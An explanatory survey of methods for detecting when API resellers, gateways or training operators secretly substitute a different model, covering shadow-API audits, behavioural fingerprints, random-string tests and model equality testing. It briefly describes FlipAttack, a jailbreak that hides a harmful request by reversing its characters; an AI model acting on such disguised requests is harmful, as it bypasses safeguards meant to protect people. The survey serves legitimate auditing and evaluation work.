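# Detecting undeclared partial substitution of AI training runs and deployed models

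## What counts as substitution, and what a verifier compares

Most people who use a large language model don't have a copy of it. They send text to a company that runs the model on its own computers, usually through an *API* (an interface that lets one program send requests to another), and pay by the amount of text that goes in and out. The company states which model it is running, but customers see little besides the answers. Similarly, a developer can state what data, procedure and chips it used to train a model, but outsiders see at most the finished model.

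Such a statement is a *declaration*. The party that makes it is the *operator*, and the party that checks it is the *verifier*. The operator may be a model's developer, a company that serves other people's models, a reseller or a data centre owner. *Substitution* means that the operator has replaced what it declared with something else. The hard cases are partial ones, where the declaration holds for nine requests in ten, all but one stretch of the training, or most of the chips' working hours.

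Customers have the clearest reason to care about substitution, because they may not get the model they pay for. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) list what a provider might serve instead: a smaller model from the same family (70 billion parameters instead of 405 billion, say), a compressed copy, a retrained variant, or a model from another family. Most of these save the provider money, but a provider may also reroute requests because the advertised model is overloaded. Researchers care because they publish results under a model's name. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) point out that public benchmarks such as HELM test models through third-party APIs, so a degraded copy behind the API can lower the advertised model's score. Safety evaluators need the public to get the same model they tested. States considering limits on AI training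 want to know that their rivals keep to them. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue that a state may refuse to restrain itself without such assurance.

### How a model answers, and what training leaves behind

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The serving software picks one and appends it to the text, and the model runs again. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which "know" has a probability of 49.75%, "have" 43.91%, "need" 3.18%, and all other tokens together about 3%.

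The software can pick a token in several ways. Under *greedy decoding* it always takes the most probable one. Otherwise it draws at random, usually after adjusting the probabilities. The most common adjustment uses a *temperature* T. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. At a temperature of 0.5, "know" in the list above would rise to about 56% and "need" would fall to about 0.2%. Temperatures above 1 make the probabilities more even. Top-k and top-p cutoffs remove unlikely tokens, and penalties lower the probability of tokens that have already appeared. The provider may also put a *system prompt* before the user's text. It contains instructions that the user often can't see, and it changes the probabilities of everything that follows.

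Models can also differ in precision. A model's *weights* are the billions of numbers set during training, and providers commonly store each one in 16 bits. Storing them in 8 or 4 bits, called *quantization*, makes the model cheaper to run and slightly changes its probabilities.

A training run leaves more traces than a conversation does. The developer feeds data to the model in batches, in some order, and adjusts the weights after each batch. The developer also saves *checkpoints* (copies of the weights at one moment) and keeps logs of settings and error rates. The run occupies a number of chips for a number of hours, and those chips use electricity. A verifier may see all of these traces or none of them.

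### Whole and partial substitution

Fix a prompt. Write P for the distribution of responses that the declared model would give to it, and R for the distribution that the substitute would give. If the operator diverts a random share ρ of requests to the substitute, customers receive responses from the mixture

Q = (1 − ρ)P + ρR.

The share ρ is the *substitution rate*. An honest operator has ρ = 0, whole substitution is ρ = 1, and partial substitution is anything in between. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) uses the same formula with a different letter and calls the partial case "dilution".

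A customer can learn very little from one response about which model wrote it. Suppose that, for some prompt, the declared model answers "know" 50% of the time and "have" 44%, while the substitute answers "know" 30% of the time and "have" 64%. If the operator sends a tenth of requests to the substitute, customers get "know" 48% of the time and "have" 46%. Before a customer sees the response, the chance that the substitute wrote it is 10%. If the response is "have", the chance by Bayes' rule becomes 0.1 × 0.64 / 0.46, or about 14%.

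Repeating the request slowly makes the difference easier to detect. Over 1,000 requests, an honest operator would return "have" about 440 times and this operator about 460 times, but chance alone typically shifts such a count by about 16 in either direction. Over 10,000 requests, the gap grows to 200 while chance shifts the count by about 50, so the difference stands out.

Real responses run to hundreds of tokens, and some contain a phrase that the declared model would hardly ever write, which can be strong evidence that a different model produced that response. But a genuine response gives the customer no evidence about which model will serve the next request, and at ρ = 0.1 nine responses in ten are genuine.

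For training, ρ is the share of segments that the operator replaced, and for a data centre it is the share of chip time. The mixture formula also applies to records that a verifier can sample piece by piece, but not to finished weights. Each segment starts from the weights that the previous one produced, so replacing one segment changes all the later ones and leaves no part of the final model unaffected.

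### False alarms and power

A verifier can err by flagging an honest operator or by missing a real substitution. The *false-alarm rate* is the probability of the first error. *Power* is the probability that the verifier flags a real substitution, at a stated rate ρ and number of observations. Both figures are needed to judge a test, because a test that never flags anyone has a false-alarm rate of zero but no power.

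When cheating is rare, most of the operators a test flags can be honest, even if the test has high power and a low false-alarm rate. Suppose that 20 operators in 1,000 substitute, and that a test has 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate. It will flag 16 of the operators who substitute and 49 of those who don't, so about three in four flags will be wrong.

How fast power falls as ρ shrinks depends on what the verifier can recognise. In the "know" and "have" example, the signal grows in proportion to ρ and to the number of requests, while the noise grows with the square root of that number. Halving ρ therefore quadruples the requests needed. The number needed grows more slowly if the verifier can identify a replaced item with certainty by inspecting it. The chance of finding at least one in n random checks is then 1 − (1 − ρ)^n. For a 95% chance, 29 checks suffice at ρ = 0.1 and 299 at ρ = 0.01,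 so the number of checks is about proportional to 1/ρ. Text rarely allows such certainty, but Zhang and colleagues find roughly this slower growth when a substitute produces enough responses that look odd on their own.

All these calculations assume that the operator diverts requests at random. An operator that can spot a test may send it to the genuine model, a tactic that Cai and colleagues call benchmark evasion. The diversion rate among the verifier's requests is then zero, whatever the rate is for other users.

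### Innocent causes of difference

Honest operators also produce outputs that don't match. In one trial by Cai and colleagues, greedy responses from commercial services never exactly matched those from a local run of the same model across 100 prompts. Such mismatches have various causes, and a verifier who ignores those causes will accuse many honest operators.

Sampling settings are the most obvious example. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) note in *API-TAIL* that providers choose temperatures, cutoffs, penalties and default system prompts, usually without documenting them. In earlier profiling, they found that one model's developer penalized repeated tokens at its own endpoint (one provider's address for one model), so even the official service is not simply the plain model.

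Quantization is the next case, and providers don't always mention it. When Gao and colleagues examined nine providers in 2024, only two disclosed any optimization that alters outputs. One reported quantization and the other semantic caching, which reuses stored answers for similar requests.

Serving software can substantially change a model's test score, even when the weights are the same. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five models through five popular serving programs and a reference program, using the same weights, hardware, prompts and greedy decoding. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, one 7-billion-parameter model scored 78.47% on the reference program and 61.87% on Ollama. Much of that gap came from two hidden defaults. Ollama added an extra start marker to the prompt even when the researchers had set it to leave the text unchanged,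 and it applied an unrequested repetition penalty. Removing the marker recovered 7.35 points in their follow-up test, and switching off the penalty recovered 11.67.

Once the researchers had corrected such defaults, smaller differences with no consistent direction remained, caused by caching and by the order in which the chip adds numbers. The ranking of the five models stayed the same in 19 of 20 comparisons, so the software seldom makes a weak model look strong. The problem for a verifier is that it does make a model look like a slightly different one. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (2026), a separate comparison that includes models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, also found effects that depended strongly on the model and were larger on factual questions than on tests of bias.

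Pape and colleagues also report a result that is awkward for safety evaluators. Switching only the serving program changed the same 7-billion-parameter model's vulnerability to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards, by 8.9 percentage points.

Hardware can also change a model's output. Computers round numbers, so (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c) in the last digits. The type of chip, the number of chips and the *batch size* (how many requests the machine processes together) all affect the order of addition. Yuan and colleagues tested twelve combinations of these at the same 16-bit precision, using greedy decoding throughout. One reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the combinations. The variation disappeared at 32-bit precision.

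Batch size is the one factor customers cannot control, because it depends on who else is using the service. According to an analysis by the company Thinking Machines Lab, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), varying server load is the primary reason identical requests get different answers.

The probabilities quoted earlier, with "know" at 49.75% and "have" at 43.91%, come from this experiment. In another run of the same model on the same question, "have" was at 46.65% and "know" at 46.64%, so greedy decoding picked "have" and the answers diverged. The probability of "have" therefore shifted by nearly three points without any substitution, whereas diverting a tenth of all requests in the invented example moved it by two. Yuan and colleagues chose a point where two runs diverged, so the shift is not typical of every token. Still, a verifier who only counted words could establish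 that something differed but not what caused the difference.

Finally, bugs can produce wrong outputs even when a provider serves exactly the declared weights. Gao and colleagues note, for example, that a provider may implement a sampling setting incorrectly.

### What the verifier has to compare with

Every check compares the operator's outputs or records against a *reference*. What the check can prove depends mostly on which reference is available.

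If the developer has published the weights, the verifier can run its own copy of the model. It can then generate as many answers as its compute allows and calculate the probability the declared model assigns to any text the operator returned. This copy is the most informative reference for text, but it does not show which temperature, system prompt or precision the operator used.

For a closed model served by a reseller, the verifier can compare the reseller's outputs with samples from an endpoint it trusts, normally the developer's own. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) makes such comparisons for unofficial resellers. It warns that passing the test does not certify faithful service, because a pass shows only that the sampled outputs revealed no difference.

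When the developer is also the operator under suspicion, the verifier has no independent endpoint to compare against, only the operator's earlier outputs. Gao and colleagues propose running the same statistical test with those outputs as the reference. A difference shows that something changed between the two dates, but a match doesn't establish that the operator was honest on the first date.

In a data centre, the reference may be recordings of electrical power or network traffic from chips that were doing permitted work. The weakness of this reference is incomplete coverage, because a permitted program that nobody recorded can look as unusual as a forbidden one.

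When there is only the declaration, the verifier can use the operator's own data, code and checkpoints for *re-execution*, which means running a declared piece of work again to see whether it gives the declared result. This can expose a false account of declared work, but it can't reveal work the operator didn't declare, which is why Baker and colleagues would also add up the chips' total use.

Operators can make verification easier by cooperating. Most tests on text check whether the outputs fit a distribution. *DiFR* (2025) distinguishes these from checks that use a shared *sampling seed*, the number that fixes the random draws. A verifier who has the seed can check whether the declared model should have produced a particular token.

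### When the declaration leaves settings open

Researchers disagree about whether a provider has substituted a model if it advertises the model by name, doesn't state its precision, and serves its weights rounded to 8 bits. Cai and colleagues would say it has, because they count a quantized copy as an alternative model. Gao and colleagues would also count this as substitution, because they accept the published weights only at full precision or 16 bits. Mei and colleagues treat 8-bit endpoints as ordinary honest ones and 4-bit endpoints as a special case.

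Temperature raises the same difficulty. Zhang and colleagues don't look for changes in temperature, decoding or reasoning effort, reasoning that a gateway that bills by the token gains nothing from them. That makes sense if the concern is fraud, but a safety evaluator who needs the deployed system to behave like the tested one would count some of these changes as substitution.

The verifier has to test a *composite null hypothesis*. A *reference configuration* c is an exact setup that would count as correct, and the verifier collects these in a set C. The operator is honest if some c in C accounts for its outputs. Gao and colleagues use a set of two and flag an endpoint only if its outputs differ significantly from both. An honest provider matches one of the two, so the false-alarm rate stays at the level they set. But the rule reduces the test's power, and the loss tends to grow with the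 set, because each configuration added to avoid flagging honest providers is another that a dishonest provider's outputs might resemble closely enough to pass.

A declaration that named the precision, the sampling settings and the system prompt would make much of this a question of fact. Without one, somebody has to decide what belongs in C, and collecting more samples can't settle that choice. Declarations about training need the same care. If they leave the chip type open, an honest re-execution may produce slightly different weights, so the parties have to agree in advance how large a difference they will accept.

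## Resold access to commercial models: whole and partial replacement

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't publish the weights of their leading models, so a verifier checking a reseller has to use the developer's own API as the reference. Resellers do well partly because many people can't easily buy from the developer. OpenAI's API isn't directly accessible from China, Russia or Iran, for instance, and official prices can be too high for a student or a small laboratory.

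### Shadow APIs in published research

*Real Money, Fake Models* calls an intermediary a *shadow API* if it sells closed models using its own credentials, gets around the developer's regional restrictions, and doesn't document where its answers come from. This excludes Microsoft's Azure, which sells OpenAI's models openly, and OpenRouter, a marketplace that discloses which provider it forwards requests to.

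To find these services, the auditors started with papers accepted at ICLR 2024 and ACL 2024. Of the 2,113 papers with public code, 92 called a language model API, and 21 of those 92 sent requests to a shadow API. The auditors recognized these cases by code that paired an official model name with a web address that wasn't the official provider's. They then searched GitHub for those addresses, found more projects and addresses, and repeated the search until nothing new turned up. They ended with 17 services and 187 papers, 116 of which had been accepted at peer-reviewed venues. Because the 187 papers came from a search for known addresses, they can't be used to calculate how often researchers use shadow APIs. The 21 of 92 is closer to a rate of use, at least for those two conferences.

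Individuals who disclosed no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services. Four services had shut down by the time the auditors wrote up their results.

The auditors tested three sellers in depth between September and December 2025, and call them A, E and H. They chose these sellers for their popularity, public access and wide range of models. They tested eight models from each, for a total of 24 endpoints. The results below describe these three sellers, not the whole market. Seller E was unusually open about its supply, which came from more than 54 upstream sources, some of which it labelled as reverse-engineered, distilled or degraded. The auditors used only the endpoints that E labelled as official.

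### Identifying a model by its answers

A *behavioural fingerprint* is a pattern in how a model answers a fixed set of questions. The auditors took fingerprints with a tool called LLMmap. The user first sends a curated set of questions to models whose identity is known, and trains the tool on the answers. LLMmap represents each model's answers as a list of numbers, treated as a point in space. The user then sends the same questions to the suspect endpoint and measures the straight-line distance from its point to each stored point. The model with the nearest point is the best match, and the distance indicates how good that match is.

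The auditors' library held 60 models, including the eight on sale. Official endpoints didn't exactly match their own reference points. OpenAI's GPT-5 endpoint was at a distance of 13.14 from its reference point, and its GPT-4o-mini endpoint was at 20.01. The auditors therefore compared each seller's distance with the official endpoint's distance for the same model.

Eleven of the 24 endpoints (45.83%) matched some other model. Three more (12.50%) matched the right model, but at over 1.25 times the official distance. To measure LLMmap's error rates, the auditors built six endpoints of their own, three honest and three that secretly ran another model. LLMmap wrongly flagged the honest ones in 3% of trials and missed the substitutes in 5%. With a 3% false-alarm rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce less than one mismatch on average, so false alarms don't explain the eleven mismatches. However,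 the test was easy because every substitute was in LLMmap's library and answered every request sent to its endpoint.

These are seven of the eleven mismatches, with the price each seller charged as a multiple of the official price:

| Sold as | Seller | Nearest match | Distance to match | Official endpoint's distance | Price multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | A | GLM-4-9B | 20.88 | 13.14 | 1.00 |
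| GPT-5 | E | GLM-4-9B | 23.50 | 13.14 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5-mini | H | GPT-5 | 18.04 | 14.57 | 1.09 |
| GPT-4o-mini | H | Qwen2.5-7B | 17.43 | 20.01 | 1.09 |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | A | Gemini-2.5-flash | 17.02 | 17.54 | 7.10 to 7.25 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | A | DeepSeek-Chat | 19.02 | 17.04 | 0.61 to 0.62 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | H | Gemma-2-9B | 23.40 | 11.83 | 0.80 |

Some of these cases are much more convincing than others, and the one involving GPT-4o-mini at seller H looks strong. The answers seller H returned were fairly close to the reference point for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and accuracy dropped sharply on AIME 2025, a set of competition math problems. When the auditors ran Qwen2.5-7B themselves, it scored 3.33% on AIME 2025, against 14.44% for the official GPT-4o-mini. The two models scored less than two points apart on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, so a customer who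 tested only science questions might not have noticed a difference.

The GPT-5 cases are harder to believe as stated. GLM-4-9B has only nine billion parameters, and it would be very surprising if it came close to GPT-5 at competition mathematics. Yet the endpoints at A and E scored only 2.22 to 7.78 points below the official one. The auditors acknowledge that this gap is much smaller than the difference between the models would predict. LLMmap always returns the closest model in its library, even when the match is poor, so the real substitute may have been a stronger model missing from the library. The sellers may also have sent some requests to GPT-5 and the rest elsewhere. The audit didn't test for partial substitution, and its results can't distinguish between these explanations.

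In four of the eleven mismatches, the fingerprint matched a larger or newer relative of the advertised model. OpenAI charges five times as much for GPT-5 as for GPT-5-mini, so a seller has no obvious reason to supply GPT-5 to customers who ordered GPT-5-mini. It seems at least as likely that the fingerprint check confused two related models. So although 45.83% of endpoints failed the check, the share whose sellers deliberately substituted another model could be much lower.

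### Prices

The auditors highlighted three pricing patterns. Seller A charged the full official price for a "GPT-5" that matched GLM-4-9B. Seller H charged 9% more than the official price for a "GPT-4o-mini" that matched Qwen2.5-7B. Seller A also charged over seven times Google's price for a "Gemini-2.0-flash" that matched Gemini-2.5-flash. *Real Money, Fake Models* describes this last pattern as charging a premium for a cheaper model, but Gemini-2.5-flash was cheaper only on A's own price list. Google charged more for it than for Gemini-2.0-flash, so A's customers may have overpaid for a better model than they ordered.

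Sellers who charged more were not clearly more honest. Seller E sold the GPT and Gemini models at roughly 30% below the official price and had two mismatches among its eight endpoints, against five for A and four for H. In a regression across all 24 endpoints, the auditors found no significant relation between a seller's price and the accuracy it lost. They conclude that price isn't even a weak signal of quality, but 24 endpoints from three sellers are too few to establish that, because so small a sample could easily miss a real but modest relation. The individual cases do show that paying full price doesn't guarantee getting the declared model.

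### Divergence, substitution and intent

All three sellers' Gemini-2.5-flash endpoints passed the identity check, although seller A's distance was high. They also produced the most striking failure in the audit. On MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions in the style of US medical licensing exams, the official endpoint scored 83.82% and the sellers' endpoints scored about 37%. On a legal reasoning test, the sellers' endpoints scored 40 to 43 points below the official one.

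The auditors conjecture that the sellers ran the real model but saved money by cutting or switching off its *thinking budget* (the text it may generate to reason before answering). This might be right, but their data give reasons for doubt. DeepSeek-Chat, which doesn't reason before answering, got about 73% of the same medical questions right at its official endpoint. And a statistical comparison of answers to the competition mathematics problems, where a loss of reasoning should hurt most, found no difference between the official Gemini-2.5-flash and any of the three resold ones. A truncated prompt or a cut-off answer would also fit the results. The three sellers agreed with the official endpoint on 49.57% to 49.65% of the medical questions. These figures are so close that they may have a common cause, such as a shared supplier or an interaction between resold endpoints and the auditors'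 test.

Cases like this show why the auditors distinguish three claims. They report *divergence* when an endpoint's accuracy, speed or answers differ from the official ones, without concluding which model is running. They report evidence of *substitution* only if the fingerprint matches a particular other model, and they treat even that match as support rather than proof. If a seller charges for one model while the fingerprint matches another, they call this a *deceptive model claim*, but they state that the term doesn't establish intent. This caution is sensible because a seller that buys from dozens of suppliers could pass on a substitute without knowing it.

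The seller's intent hardly matters to researchers who rely on the answers. The auditors tried FlipAttack, a jailbreak that disguises a harmful request by reversing its characters, and scored how harmful the responses were. On one set of harmful requests, the official Gemini-2.5-flash scored 0.90, compared with about 0.67 for the resold versions. Anyone testing the attack through these sellers would have concluded that Google's model resists it better than it does.

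### Ten gateways, one response at a time

A fingerprint that pools all of an endpoint's answers can't show how many requests a substitute handled. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, came closer to measuring this by classifying each response separately. They used their toolkit, GateScope, to examine ten commercial *gateways*, which offer several developers' models through one API and one bill.

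GateScope has 55 questions on competition mathematics, graduate-level science, geography and events from 2021 to 2025. Each response must list the reasoning steps and then the final answer in a fixed format. The software records features such as whether the answer is correct, the number and length of the steps, and whether the response contains mathematical typesetting. The researchers collected responses from the official endpoints of 24 models and trained one classifier per model to distinguish its responses from all others.

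The classifier recognised 97% of GPT-5's responses from OpenAI's own endpoint as GPT-5's. The rate was the same for one gateway and between 89% and 95% for four others. For the remaining four gateways that offered the model, the rates were 71%, 48%, 35% and 13%.

Lin and colleagues didn't measure how often the classifier mistakes each possible substitute for the declared model, so their percentages can't distinguish partial from whole substitution. If the classifier never mistakes the substitute's responses for GPT-5's, the fall from 97% to 48% corresponds to a substitution rate of about 51%. But the gateway could have replaced every request and still scored 48% if the classifier makes that mistake nearly half the time. An added system prompt could also lower the score without any substitution.

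The researchers also tested memory with a 25-turn conversation. They told the model that it was a toy expert whose favourite toy was LEGO, changed the favourite to Transformers at turn 11, and asked about both facts at the end. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered correctly in all five runs, while two gateways' versions failed in all five. A gateway could cause this by switching to a weaker model during the conversation. It could also keep the declared model but silently drop the early turns to save tokens, so that the model receives a different request from the one the customer sent. Oddly, the official Claude 3.5 Haiku failed on both facts in every run, while one gateway's version answered correctly in nearly every run.

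Accurate billing did not reliably indicate that a gateway served the model it advertised. One gateway charged 62.8% more for GPT-4o than its published rates implied, yet the classifier recognised 90% of its responses as GPT-4o's. Another billed exactly the right amount, but only 47% of its responses passed the classifier's check.

Lin and colleagues also timed the responses, because switching between models should make response times more variable. They treat timing only as a supporting signal, and it probably deserves even less weight. *Real Money, Fake Models* recommends flagging an endpoint if the standard deviation of its response times exceeds 15% of their mean. For the official GPT-4o, the gateway study measured 35% to 67%, depending on the type of question, so a verifier who applied the 15% limit to single requests would flag the genuine model.

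The gateway timings are also strangely regular. On the mathematics questions for GPT-4o, one gateway's fastest, median and slowest times are all 2.24 times the official ones, and another's are all 1.73 times as long. A similar pattern appears for GPT-5. Independent measurements would hardly line up so exactly. The timings can't support a conclusion until someone explains the pattern, and it would be good for other researchers to repeat the rest of the study too.

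### Estimating the share with random strings

To estimate the substitution rate from the percentage of odd responses, a verifier has to know how often the substitute's responses look odd. *IRIS*, the audit that Zhang and colleagues published in July 2026, measures this before querying the suspect endpoint. Like the other methods here, it needs only the text that the endpoint returns.

The auditor asks the model for something random, such as a coin flip, a digit, a string of eight digits or a string of sixteen zeros and ones. Language models are bad at producing random output. When the researchers asked a local copy of Qwen3-8B for a random digit 120 times, it gave the same response every time. No answer is correct, so the responses reflect the model's biases rather than factual knowledge, and these biases differ between models.

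The auditor first collects many such strings from the official endpoint and from a library of plausible substitutes. Software turns each string into 179 numbers that describe, for example, how often each symbol occurs, which symbols follow which, and how long the runs of repeated symbols are. A classifier learns from these numbers which model wrote which string. Shown a new string y, it returns a probability for each model in the library, including the declared one. The score of the string is

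s(y) = −log(probability that the declared model wrote y).

The score is about 0.1 if the classifier gives the declared model a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if the probability is 0.01. A high score therefore means that the string would be unusual for the declared model.

To detect whole substitution, the auditor averages the scores of several responses and flags the endpoint if the average is higher than that of almost any honest batch. Among 17 models that the researchers accessed through OpenRouter, eight responses were enough to rank a substitute above the declared model 99% of the time.

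An average is less useful if the operator diverts only some requests, because the genuine responses drown out the others. So for partial substitution the auditor counts instead. They fix a threshold that few honest responses exceed and call any response above it *atypical*. Three shares then matter. The share of the declared model's own responses that are atypical is α, and the share of the substitute's responses that are atypical is q. The auditor measures both in advance. The share of atypical responses from the suspect endpoint is f. If the operator replaces a random share ρ of requests, then on average

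f = (1 − ρ)α + ρq,

and solving for ρ gives

ρ = (f − α)/(q − α).

Suppose that 1% of the declared model's strings are atypical (α = 0.01) and 51% of the substitute's are (q = 0.51). The auditor sends 100 requests and finds 16 atypical responses (f = 0.16). The estimated substitution rate ρ is then (0.16 − 0.01)/(0.51 − 0.01) = 0.30. With 100 requests, chance alone typically moves f by nearly 4 percentage points and the estimate of ρ by about 7, so the true rate could easily be 0.2 or 0.4.

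The formula also shows that the method fails when q is close to α, because the denominator is then close to zero and small random variations in f cause large changes in the estimate. The difference q − α is the *margin* of a pair of models, and the auditor needs a large enough margin to get a useful estimate.

### Fixing the number of requests in advance

Once α and q are known, the auditor chooses a false-alarm rate, a power and the smallest ρ worth detecting, then calculates the fewest requests that achieve that false-alarm rate and power at that ρ. They repeat this for each type of random-string prompt, choose the cheapest type, and fix the prompt, the threshold and the number of requests before querying the suspect.

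With α = 0.01, q = 0.51, a false-alarm rate of at most 5% and a power of 90%, the auditor needs 23 requests to catch a substitution rate of 0.3, and flags the endpoint if two or more responses are atypical. To catch a rate of 0.1, the auditor needs about 110 requests and flags the endpoint if four or more are atypical. Fixing the number of requests and the threshold in advance prevents the auditor from continuing until the results happen to look bad, and lets a customer know what the audit will cost.

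In practice nobody knows α and q exactly, so a test can fall short of its planned power. Zhang and colleagues tried the whole planning procedure with a target of 90% power at ρ = 0.3. The plans used 112 requests on average and achieved 73% power, and only 17.8% of the pairs reached the target. The researchers had estimated the shares for each pair from only about 33 responses. To reach the target power, a verifier has to collect more samples from the official endpoint first, which costs money but doesn't involve the suspect.

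### Results on mixed traffic

For the main test, the researchers mixed real responses from the 17 models. Each model could serve as the declared model or the substitute, which made 272 ordered pairs. They kept the 218 pairs with a margin of at least 0.15 and allowed 80 requests per audit. They then removed the substitute from the library to see how well the audit worked on an unfamiliar model.

| Share replaced (ρ) | Flagged, substitute in library | Average estimate of ρ | Flagged, substitute not in library | Average lower bound on ρ |
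|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.03 | 3% | 0.02 |
| 0.05 | 11% | 0.06 | 14% | 0.04 |
| 0.10 | 30% | 0.10 | 32% | 0.07 |
| 0.20 | 67% | 0.20 | 61% | 0.14 |
| 0.30 | 85% | 0.30 | 78% | 0.20 |
| 0.50 | 96% | 0.50 | 91% | 0.34 |

At ρ = 0.3, the audit detected substitution 85% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 1.7%. At ρ = 0.1, it missed seven cases in ten. Its estimates are good on average, but the estimate from a single audit is noisier. In a live test through OpenRouter, the researchers replaced 30% of GPT-4.1's responses with those of Qwen3-8B, and the audit estimated the replaced share at 43%.

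The false-alarm rate was well above the average for some pairs, reaching 9% or more for one pair in twenty and 55.7% for the worst pair. These high rates occurred when the fresh sample of honest responses happened to contain no atypical ones, so any atypical response counted as strong evidence of substitution. A stricter test cut the average rate to 0.65% and lowered the power to 0.78, but the worst pair still had a rate of 39%. An operator accused on the basis of such a test could reasonably ask for the false-alarm rate for its own model rather than the average.

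The 54 pairs without enough margin are a more serious limitation. Many pair close relatives, such as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o-mini or different sizes of Qwen3, and a cheaper relative of the declared model is also the most natural substitute for a dishonest reseller. In other pairs, the declared model, such as GPT-4.1 or Gemini-2.5-flash, produces such ordinary output that even an unrelated model's strings rarely look atypical by comparison. The researchers can reliably detect a substitution rate of 0.3 (with a power of at least 0.95) in only about half of all 272 pairs.

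Removing the substitute from the library had little effect on detection, presumably because the threshold depends on what is normal for the declared model. The estimate of ρ becomes less precise because q is now unknown. Since q can't exceed 1, the auditor can still conclude that ρ is at least (f − α)/(1 − α). In the worked example, this gives 0.15/0.99, so the auditor could say only that the operator replaced at least 15% of requests. Naming the substitute also becomes unreliable. The software recognised responses from an unlisted model as foreign only 19% of the time, which is a reason to doubt any method that names the closest model on file. Fingerprints can also be imitated, so even a good match doesn't prove that the declared model is answering.

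The calculations assume that the operator picks the diverted requests independently. Real gateways may divert them in bursts, e.g. when the advertised model is overloaded. The researchers simulated bursts averaging 16 requests for one pair that the audit otherwise caught every time, and the audit caught it only 77% of the time. The estimated rate was still right on average, but its 95% confidence intervals contained the true rate only 35% of the time. A verifier can reduce this problem by spreading requests over hours or days.

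Zhang and colleagues created all of these mixtures themselves. The results show that the method can detect partial substitution, but the researchers didn't find a real gateway doing it.

### When the model is right and the settings differ

IRIS isn't designed to detect changes in settings, but some of them trigger an alarm. The researchers ran the partial-substitution audit on endpoints that served the declared model with altered settings for every request. The audit raised an alarm 8% of the time for a small change in temperature and 61% of the time for a change between minimal and high reasoning effort, compared with 78% for a different model in the same experiment. An honest reseller with a different default reasoning effort could therefore fail the audit more often than it passes.

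The same issue appears when several companies serve one open-weight model. OpenRouter lets customers choose which company answers, so the researchers took three such models, sent random-string prompts to each company and compared the companies in pairs. They could tell 14 of the 15 pairs apart. For each pair, they used whichever of two prompts separated the companies better, which makes false alarms somewhat more likely, but not nearly enough to explain 14 detections. The companies in the remaining pair served Llama 3.3 70B in two different 16-bit formats.

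Zhang and colleagues attribute the differences to quantization and to *kernels*, the low-level programs that do the arithmetic on the chip. This is plausible, since a company that declared 4-bit weights for a DeepSeek model was clearly distinguishable from one that declared 8-bit weights. But other things also varied between companies, and two that both declared 8-bit weights for Mistral Nemo were perfectly distinguishable. The researchers can't say how much of each difference comes from precision, software or something else.

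Mistral developed Mistral Nemo, and its own endpoint differed from those of all three resellers in the comparison. A verifier who treated Mistral's endpoint as the only correct reference would have to flag all three, even if they served the published weights.

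## Open-weight models served in many legitimate ways

Mistral publishes the weights of Mistral Nemo, so a verifier who doubts a reseller can download the model and run it instead of relying on Mistral's endpoint. Meta's Llama models, Google's Gemma models and many of Alibaba's Qwen models also have open weights, and many companies serve them. Verification is still difficult, mostly because the weights don't show which settings a company uses.

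### Comparing two samples of answers

Gao and colleagues send the same prompts to a company and to a local copy of the model, collect several answers from each, and test whether both sets could have come from one distribution. They call this *model equality testing*. The test needs a measure of how similar two answers are, so they count the positions where both answers have the same token. "The bank opened in" and "The bank closed in" match at three positions out of four.

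The test compares three averages, always using answers to the same prompt: the similarity among local answers (A), the similarity among the company's answers (B), and the similarity between a local answer and one of the company's (C). The statistic is

D = A + B − 2C.

If both sets come from the same distribution, the three averages differ only by chance and D is close to zero. Otherwise, answers tend to resemble their own set more than the other, and D is larger. D estimates the *maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD. To learn how large D can get by chance, the verifier can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recalculate D each time. An endpoint fails if its real D exceeds, say, 95% of the shuffled values.

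Counting the positions where two answers match gives some information from every pair. Checking for identical answers would be simpler, but long answers rarely repeat exactly, so a small sample may contain no duplicates.

Gao and colleagues tried the test on five open models, prompting each to continue 25 short Wikipedia excerpts for up to 50 tokens at temperature 1. With ten answers per prompt and a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked versions. (A watermark slightly biases the choice of tokens so that software can later recognise the text.) The test usually missed the difference between 32-bit and 16-bit weights. It detected every case in which an unrelated model fully replaced the original, but only about three-quarters of cases in which one Llama model replaced another.

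They then audited 31 endpoints at nine companies in the summer of 2024, for less than a dollar per audit, and flagged 11. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and one differed from the published Llama 3 8B weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo does. Perplexity may still have served the genuine weights. In the samples that Gao and colleagues print, all three of Perplexity's continuations name the same publisher and year, whereas the local copy's vary. A lower temperature or a top-p cutoff would reduce the variation in the genuine model's output in the same way. The researchers had requested temperature 1, and their test assumes that the company complied.

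Together AI passed every test, although it was the only provider that disclosed quantization. Either it wasn't quantizing these endpoints or the tests didn't detect it. One of the three researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI. The team disclosed this in the paper and said it had shared nothing with any provider before publication.

### Why small shares escape the test

MMD is a squared distance, which makes the test weak against partial substitution. In the mixture Q = (1 − ρ)P + ρR, the average features of Q lie a fraction ρ of the way from those of the declared model P to those of the substitute R. Squaring gives

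MMD(P, Q) = ρ² × MMD(P, R).

At a substitution rate of 0.1, the quantity the test is meant to detect is therefore a hundredth of its value under whole substitution, while the random variation in D stays about the same.

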